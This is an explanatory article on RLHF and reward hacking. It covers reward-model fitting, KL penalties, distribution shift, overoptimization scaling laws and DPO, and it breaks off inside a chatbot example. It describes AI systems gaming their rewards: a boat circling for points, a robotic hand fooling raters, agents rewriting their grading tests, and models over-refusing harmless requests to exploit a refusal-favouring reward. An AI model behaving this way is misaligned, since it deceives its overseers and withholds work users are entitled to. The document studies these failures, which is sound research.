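# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback can fail outside its training distribution, and how reward hacking appears there

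## How human feedback becomes a reward, and where that reward has been tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. People choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it can score any answer, and then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. The method suits aims that nobody can write down as a rule but that most people recognise, such as a good summary or a helpful tone. Researchers popularised its modern form in 2017 by training agents on Atari games, and it became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

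The reward is only a prediction of what people would choose, learned from a limited sample of prompts, answers and people called the training distribution. Outside that distribution, a high reward may no longer indicate a good answer, but training still increases the reward. The model can then earn a high reward in a way that fails the reward's purpose, which is usually called reward hacking.

### From choices to a score

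The method OpenAI published for training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, became standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its three steps. First, supervised training on roughly 10,000 examples turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions. Next, people compare answers to some 33,000 prompts, and developers train the reward model on these comparisons. Finally, the model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

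*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of a preference record from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred the second reply. The record includes the choice but not the reason for it. The preferred reply is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and a reward model could fit the choice by rewarding any of those features. More records narrow the possibilities, but many different reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from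 Human Feedback*.

The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that people choose A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a gap of 2 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 2.13. The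 total loss includes only pairs that people compared.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

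The other property is that a choice between two options doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. Casper and colleagues give an example in which option A is always worth 1 to a rater. Option B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. The rater picks A in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher, even though the rater values B at 4 on average. Ratings on a scale would capture this difference, but people find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently, so most developers still use comparisons.

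### Training against the score

The model under training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The model as it stood before reinforcement learning is the reference policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it here, one draws answers from the policy, divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats and is zero when the two policies agree. The weight λ (many papers write β or τ) sets how much each nat subtracts from the reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this KL penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring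 replies. Casper and colleagues report that in early experiments without the penalty, language models often drifted into nonsensical text.

The problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where π₀(y) is the reference probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Call the distribution on the right q. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Put that into the objective, and it becomes λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = q. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum, but it shows which way they push.

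A small λ greatly magnifies small differences in reward, because the formula divides the reward by λ inside an exponential. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99.99% of the time and an odd one 0.01%, and the reward model scores the odd one higher by 1.

| λ | Factor by which the odd answer's odds grow | Its probability after training |
|---|---|---|
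| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | over 99.99% |

A gap of 1 is modest, since it means only that people would pick the odd answer 73% of the time. Yet at λ = 0.05 the trained policy gives that answer practically every time. The penalty still applies, but the gain in reward outweighs it. At λ = 0.1, for instance, the shift measures 5.7 nats, so the penalty is 0.57, while average reward rises by 0.69. If the gap is an error in the reward model, training has turned a rare bad answer into the usual one. A larger λ would have prevented this, but it would have held back real improvements by the same factor, because the formula treats true and false gaps alike.

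### Where the data run out

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a model later receives or the outputs it later produces. For RLHF, it helps to distinguish four kinds, because a reward can work under one and fail under another.

New prompts are the familiar kind of distribution shift. Developers collect comparisons on some mixture of questions, but users can ask anything. Casper and colleagues note that conversations gathered for feedback are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution well, and that on a fixed budget, collecting longer conversations means collecting fewer of them. A reward model that learned to rely on a feature that happened to accompany good answers in the data can misjudge answers on a topic where good answers lack that feature or bad ones have it.

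Even if the prompts never change, training can produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The reward model learned from answers that an earlier model wrote, and training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may include answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the score must also be reliable for the answers that optimisation leads to. A random sample of unfamiliar answers would include some that the reward model overrates and some that it underrates, but optimisation selects for the overrated ones. Past some point, quality can fall as the score rises, which researchers call overoptimization.

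The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, but this can also fail. Casper and colleagues describe how features with overestimated rewards become more common in each new batch while features with underestimated rewards disappear, so raters eventually have no better alternative to choose.

New raters or communities change what the reward should measure. In three early RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. The standard Bradley–Terry fit treats disagreements as noise around a single shared scale of quality, though some must be real differences of opinion. If 60% of raters prefer one style of answer and 40% prefer another, the fitted reward gap is about 0.4. If the reference policy produced both styles equally often, training at λ = 0.05 would make the majority's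 style more than 3,000 times as likely as the minority's. A group left out of the sample has no influence on the gap.

New kinds of action or constraint take the policy furthest from its training data. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect the next prompt. But when an assistant runs commands on a computer, each action changes what it sees next, and some actions are hard to undo. Raters who compared paragraphs of text never expressed a preference about deleting a file or overspending a budget.

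### Reward hacking with written and learned rewards

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking, which involved no human feedback. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's points as the reward. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

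This is also specification gaming, meeting the letter of a stated objective while missing its intent. Many writers use that term and "reward hacking" interchangeably. Definitions of reward hacking differ somewhat in strictness. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use the term for optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs that raise the proxy reward (the score actually in use) while lowering the true reward (the value it stands for). The boat example fits either definition.

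The boat failed in the same game it was trained on, without any distribution shift, because the reward was wrong there from the start. Anyone who thought of the lagoon could have predicted the result from the scoring rule. A learned reward has no written rule that people can inspect for loopholes. Developers fit it to agree with people on the data, so its errors are more likely to lie outside the data, where they have not checked. Its target is also people's approval, which can differ from what is good for them.

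As one remedy, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That seems right, since a person comparing two clips would surely prefer the boat that raced. The same post discussed inferring a reward from many similar games, but warned that a neural network extrapolating this way might assign high reward in regions that correspond to no sensible goal. The warning also applies to reward models, which are neural networks that extrapolate from comparisons.

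Human feedback can also be wrong in the data used to train the reward model. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same to the raters. The reward model accurately predicted the raters' mistaken choices.

### Three different failures

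At least three separate faults can make a model trained with RLHF behave badly in a new situation, and they need different fixes. People tend to describe them all as a failure to generalise. One way to tell them apart is to check how the training reward would score the bad behaviour.

If a policy behaves badly but earns a high reward, the reward is wrong. Examples include the boat in the lagoon, the hand in front of the camera, and a language model that has found answers its reward model overrates. In each case training rewarded the behavior, so the fix has to address the reward, through better data, fresh comparisons, or weaker optimization of the score.

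Sometimes the training reward never covered a situation. A reward model will return a number for any text, including a log of commands from an agent, but if raters never compared anything of the kind, the number doesn't reflect anyone's judgement. Often there is no number at all, because the situation arises only after training has ended. In these situations, the policy extrapolates from the ones that were scored. Correcting mistaken scores elsewhere does not help much, so someone has to decide what good behaviour in the new setting would be and then train for it.

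The remaining possibility is that the reward would correctly be low. Training gave the right rewards throughout, but the policy still learned the wrong aim, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points, 10 of them, only for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin sat at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

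The reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. But in training, "get the coin" and "run right" led to the same behaviour and so received the same reward, and running right was apparently easier to learn. The agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, and Langosco and colleagues make this retained skill part of their definition of the failure. They consider an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal potentially more dangerous than one that flounders in a new setting because it has lost a capability.

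More varied training helps, but the amount of variation needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek it anywhere. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to widen the range of cheese positions considerably before the agent stopped heading for the usual corner. Randomising a coin's position is also much easier than knowing which features happen to coincide across a million conversations.

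The boundaries between the three faults are not always sharp. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a wrong aim depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the training reward did not specify. One could just as well say that the reward did not cover the case. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. That grouping is too broad for practical purposes, because a perfect reward model would have fixed the robotic hand but would not have helped the coin agent unless the levels had changed too.

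Casper and colleagues made much the same distinction in their 2023 survey, which sorted the known problems of RLHF into those of the feedback, the reward model and the policy. They classed both a reward model that misgeneralizes from correct labels and a policy that misgeneralizes from correct rewards as fundamental limitations, which better technique within RLHF can reduce but not remove. They also mentioned reward-seeking, which was hypothetical in 2023, where a model wrongly learns to aim at the reward process itself and chooses its behaviour by what it believes its grader rewards. The survey also reflects its period in describing RLHF as the primary strategy for finetuning language models before release.

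### RLHF beside automatic graders

In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert presents RLHF as one part of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's output, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that made this method popular, had a long stage of such training, then a final stage that combined automatic checks with preference-based reward models. Several recipes from 2026 use extensive reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each domain, then distil these models into one.

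Automatic checks work only where a program can recognise success. They do not measure tone, tact or most of what people mean by helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues regard the two methods as complements. The checks are also open to reward hacking. Wang and colleagues observe that a checker which looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation. Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, and the reward then misses whatever the judging model misses. An agent working on code may even be able to change the tests used to grade it, in which case a program that rewards passing tests will reward the agent for rewriting them.

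## Training hard against a fixed reward model: experiments from 2017 to 2026

When developers fit a reward model once and keep training the policy against it, the policy's answers gradually move away from the ones people compared, even though the prompts, raters and task stay the same. Researchers have tested versions of this setup since 2017, first on games and simulated robots and later on language models. They now have formulas for how far a policy can move before its answers get worse.

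### Early failures in games, robots and summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the real score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained the reward model and the agent at the same time, as new comparisons arrived.

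The team then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. The comparisons were labelled correctly, because in these tests the team used the game's true score to decide each one. But they covered only early play, when the agent lost many points and won few, which may be why the reward model learned the value of returning the ball but not of winning the rally.

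The simulated hand that fooled its raters came from the same project, but in that case the labels were up to date and still wrong. Collecting more comparisons of the same images would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes how the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could see how far away the hand was.

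Language models showed the same pattern as Pong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. A moderate amount of this training worked very well. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

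To test how far they could optimize the reward, the researchers trained a range of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers preferred the summaries less often, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with their preferences. Such scores are worse than random ones, which would give training no direction, because they push it towards summaries that people dislike.

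The learned reward still did better than the standard automatic metric of the time, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

### Fresh labels and their limits

Christiano and colleagues concluded from the Pong result that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. If the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates, raters see those answers in the next round and mark them down, and the retrained reward model scores them lower. Stiennon and colleagues collected this feedback in large batches. Each batch mixed human-written summaries with summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and several baselines, and the team retrained its models on everything collected so far. Because the batches included these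 other sources, raters usually had something better to choose when the current policy had gone wrong.

Fresh labels do not help when the raters are fooled, as they were by the robotic hand. They are also expensive, and labelling the summaries took thousands of hours. Between batches of labels, the policy is again training against a fixed reward model.

A more recent objection is that the policy influences its own future reward. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats iterative RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing answers, and the reward model responds when developers retrain it on feedback about those answers. Each answer therefore earns a reward now and also changes the reward model that will score later answers. The exact gradient for training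 the policy has a term for each effect, but standard iterative RLHF omits the second term.

Gauthier and colleagues show that without this term, the policy can settle on poor answers that the reward model misjudges, and feedback on those answers then reinforces the errors. This could happen when raters have no better alternative to choose. They add a penalty on the policy's influence over future reward models, which prevented this failure in controlled environments and in a pipeline built on Llama-3.2-1B. That model has about a billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, so it is unclear how well the penalty works at the scale where companies would need it.

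### A larger reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes many human judgements, because each intermediate policy needs its own evaluation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

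The experiments used both ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling to optimise against the proxy reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged but still shifts the distribution of answers, and the size of that shift can be measured.

That distance depends only on n. Rank all the answers the policy might give by their proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single random answer, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u works out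 at −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural unit, because moving a bell curve sideways by some distance costs KL in proportion to the square of that distance. If R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, their data fit these formulas:

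Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets the initial improvement and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Their values depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the results well.

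The best-of-n gain, αd − βd², peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), and it falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence (d²) of 4 nats.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
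| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, the first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and going from 147 to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. Erasing the gain would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, because extra samples require a lot of compute long before they do much damage.

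Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is d = 2.7, or a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Halving β moves the peak to d = 20, or about 400 nats, whereas for best-of-n it only doubles the d at which the curve peaks. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore let reinforcement learning go much further before quality declines. These figures are only illustrative, and the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope.

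KL distances are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, presumably in part because some of its changes to the policy affected neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

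### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain these peaks. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise. If the true reward has variance V and the noise has variance W, an answer whose proxy score is x points above average has an expected true reward V/(V + W) × x points above average. With equal variances, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy score. A higher proxy score therefore still means a better answer on average, however hard one optimises.

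The gold score did fall, so either the noise had a different shape (noise with heavier tails can break this rule) or the relationship between the proxy and gold scores changed during training. Gao and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of the fall, because training moves the policy's answers outside the proxy's training distribution. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

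The gold score for a single question changes much less smoothly than the average as the proxy selects from more answers. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one small proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it selected a confused description of a tornado, which it rated far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

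The gold model makes mistakes too, but this setup treats its scores as correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures only the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its training data. It doesn't measure any additional gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, described in Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, provides some evidence from real preference data. They split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that model no longer meant higher scores from the other. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models fitted to the same kind of data are likely to share many errors.

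### What moves the peak

Larger reward models helped steadily in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell, so a larger proxy gave a higher peak that came later. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak for proxies of other sizes.

More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, every proxy improved with more data. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training on 8,000 different ones gave a substantially better result.

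Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model faster. It started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They tested only two policy sizes, and all their models were far less capable than those of 2026. They warned that none was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that are.

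The KL penalty, the standard protection against overoptimization, worked like ending training early in these experiments. At a given KL from the starting policy, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score, but the penalized policy stopped moving sooner. The penalty also made the proxy more misleading, because the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same KL with no matching improvement in the gold score.

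Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit, but said their result could be sensitive to the training settings. Either way, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves, so developers still need another measure of quality to set the limit.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total gain is k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)), which simplifies to

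R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit is therefore βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the gain is 4.2 with one round and 7.7 with four. The peak also moves k times further out but doesn't disappear. This calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as robust as the last. The feedback loop that Gauthier and colleagues describe would violate the second assumption, because errors that grow from round to round would raise β.

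### How much further more data lets you go

Gao and colleagues left open how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published an answer in September 2026. If K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

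When the budget K is small, the gain rises with the square root of K, and more data makes little difference. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data limits the gain, and moving the policy further can't help and may do harm.

The proof assumes a simplified setting with a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Someone compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy uses the outcomes to select a relevant answer. The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the policy's average gain over a policy with no information about the rewards.

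The KL budget sets one ceiling. For any positive number t, a general inequality about KL divergence gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

The term t²σ²/2 comes from the spread of rewards under the uninformed policy. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, limits the gain to at most σ√(2K). This explains the square root in Gao's formulas. High rewards are rare under a bell curve, and concentrating probability on rare answers increases the KL divergence.

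The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which a fraction p will be relevant to a given prompt on average. The comparisons provide no information about the remaining answers, so choosing one of them brings no gain over the average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward answer among roughly 2pM candidates. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The ceiling is therefore σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

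The true limit can't be far below these ceilings. Aouad and colleagues build a dataset by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which takes at most M comparisons and ranks them completely. Picking the best relevant answer from that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when K and M are large. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form of the law.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to match its preferences. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then measured the highest gold score they could reach by using each proxy to select answers to 128 new prompts, with best-of-n sampling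 and up to 8,192 samples. They also reweighted the samples by the exponential of the proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain (R²), while a fit proportional to M explained only 57% for the smallest proxy. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the square-root fit explained around 95% or 96%.

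The evidence is strong for slow growth but weaker for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well, and with noisy labels it fits slightly better. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The square root's advantage is clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments also used no human preferences and trained no policies, so the law remains a prediction for full RLHF.

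If the law holds there too, improving safety with more data requires very large increases in the number of comparisons. Doubling the dataset lets the policy move only about 0.7 nats further in KL. To let it move twice as far, developers need to square the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. To double the achievable gain, they need to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

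In the proof, the proxy gives an average score to answers it has no information about, so training past the data's limit neither helps nor hurts. But real reward models extrapolate, and some of the resulting scores are far too high. Scoring unfamiliar answers more cautiously could reduce the decline without new labels, and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which cautious scoring and averaging over several reward models reduced it. The theorem also assumes that someone picks the comparisons in advance. It doesn't cover collecting labels on the policy's latest answers, which the researchers leave to future work.

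### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), inverts the exact solution to the RLHF problem so that any policy implies a reward. This reward is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until the reward predicts people's choices. Training never scores a new answer, so the policy seems to have nothing to exploit.

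Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, quality nevertheless rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and then got worse. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well, but the best-of-n formula did about as well.

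The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each recorded pair. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the recorded answers lose must go to other answers. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with one prompt and three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third. A policy that gives the first two answers 50% each achieves the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%. The data contain no information about whether the third answer is any good.

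The researchers trained small networks on a toy problem with a single recorded preference. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the recorded sequences fell. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model would have scored the new sequences, perhaps wrongly, but these methods used only the recorded preference, which did not cover them.

IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers, so pushing them further apart doesn't lower the loss. How often the policy ranked recorded pairs correctly was not a useful warning sign for any method, because among models of the same size this accuracy had practically no relation to the quality of their summaries.

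Larger models also generally degraded less. In DPO the policy supplies its own reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help. The result therefore need not contradict their finding that policy size made no difference.

### When the reward checks only the format

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports one of the widest gaps between reward and performance, although the reward did not come from human feedback. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text answered questions about charts and received a reward only for the format of its answer. Its reward rose 4.7 times and its accuracy 1.1 times.

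This experiment is closer to the boat-racing game than to the summary experiments. The reward was not fitted to people's choices and left out accuracy from the start, so reward and accuracy could diverge even within the training distribution. The result is a useful warning against reading a rising reward curve as progress, but it can't show how quickly a learned reward fails. Yao and colleagues avoid the term RLHF because their reward was not learned from people, though they argue that any imperfect reward, including one that was, is open to the same mismatch.

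Their main experiments tested whether larger models or better rewards prevent the problem. The models saw images with questions, some harmless and some risky, and had to decide whether to answer. One reward depended mainly on whether the model refused, and it favoured refusal for borderline questions. A much larger model, acting as judge, found that the 2-billion-parameter model exploited this reward in 42.6% of its responses after training, often by refusing harmless requests. A 32-billion-parameter model did so in 18.3%, but the judge rated 54.9% of its responses worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

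Including a comparison with a reference answer in the reward helped at every model size. With this change, the 32-billion-parameter model exploited the reward in 11.9% of its responses. Its responses improved on average, but 26.4% were still worse than before.

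## A chatbot example: small reward-model error, large failure

The experiments so far measured how quality fell in particular cases. They don't show whether a reward model can do well on its own training distribution and still produce a harmful policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this question mathematically and illustrated their answer with a chatbot.

The chatbot should refuse harmful requests, such as one asking how to build a bomb. Developers include such requests in the preference data, so the reward model learns to score refusals above harmful answers. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, including in any language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. No dataset can include many examples of every style, so at least one will be very rare. The reward model can overrate harmful answers in that style with almost no effect on its average error, and training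 can then push the policy towards producing them.

Fluri and colleagues call this error-regret mismatch. The reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that scores highest under it has high regret. Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1.

### One rare style

Take a single harmful request, and let a refusal be truly worth 1 and a harmful answer 0. In the preference data for this request, 99.9% of the answers are refusals and 0.1% are harmful answers in one unusual style. The reward model correctly scores refusals at 1, but it scores the unusual style at 1.2. Its average error is

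0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1.2 = 0.0012

That is 0.12% of the difference between a good answer and a bad one. But 1.2 is more than 1, so a policy that maximises the score gives the harmful answer every time and has a regret of 1, the worst possible.

The mistake would barely affect the loss used to train the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the refusal over the harmful answer 73% of the time, while the reward model predicts 45%. But only about one pair in 500 includes the unusual style, so the mistake adds only 0.0003 to the average loss. That loss can't fall much below 0.69 anyway, because almost every pair consists of two equally good refusals, and no model can predict the choice between them better than chance.

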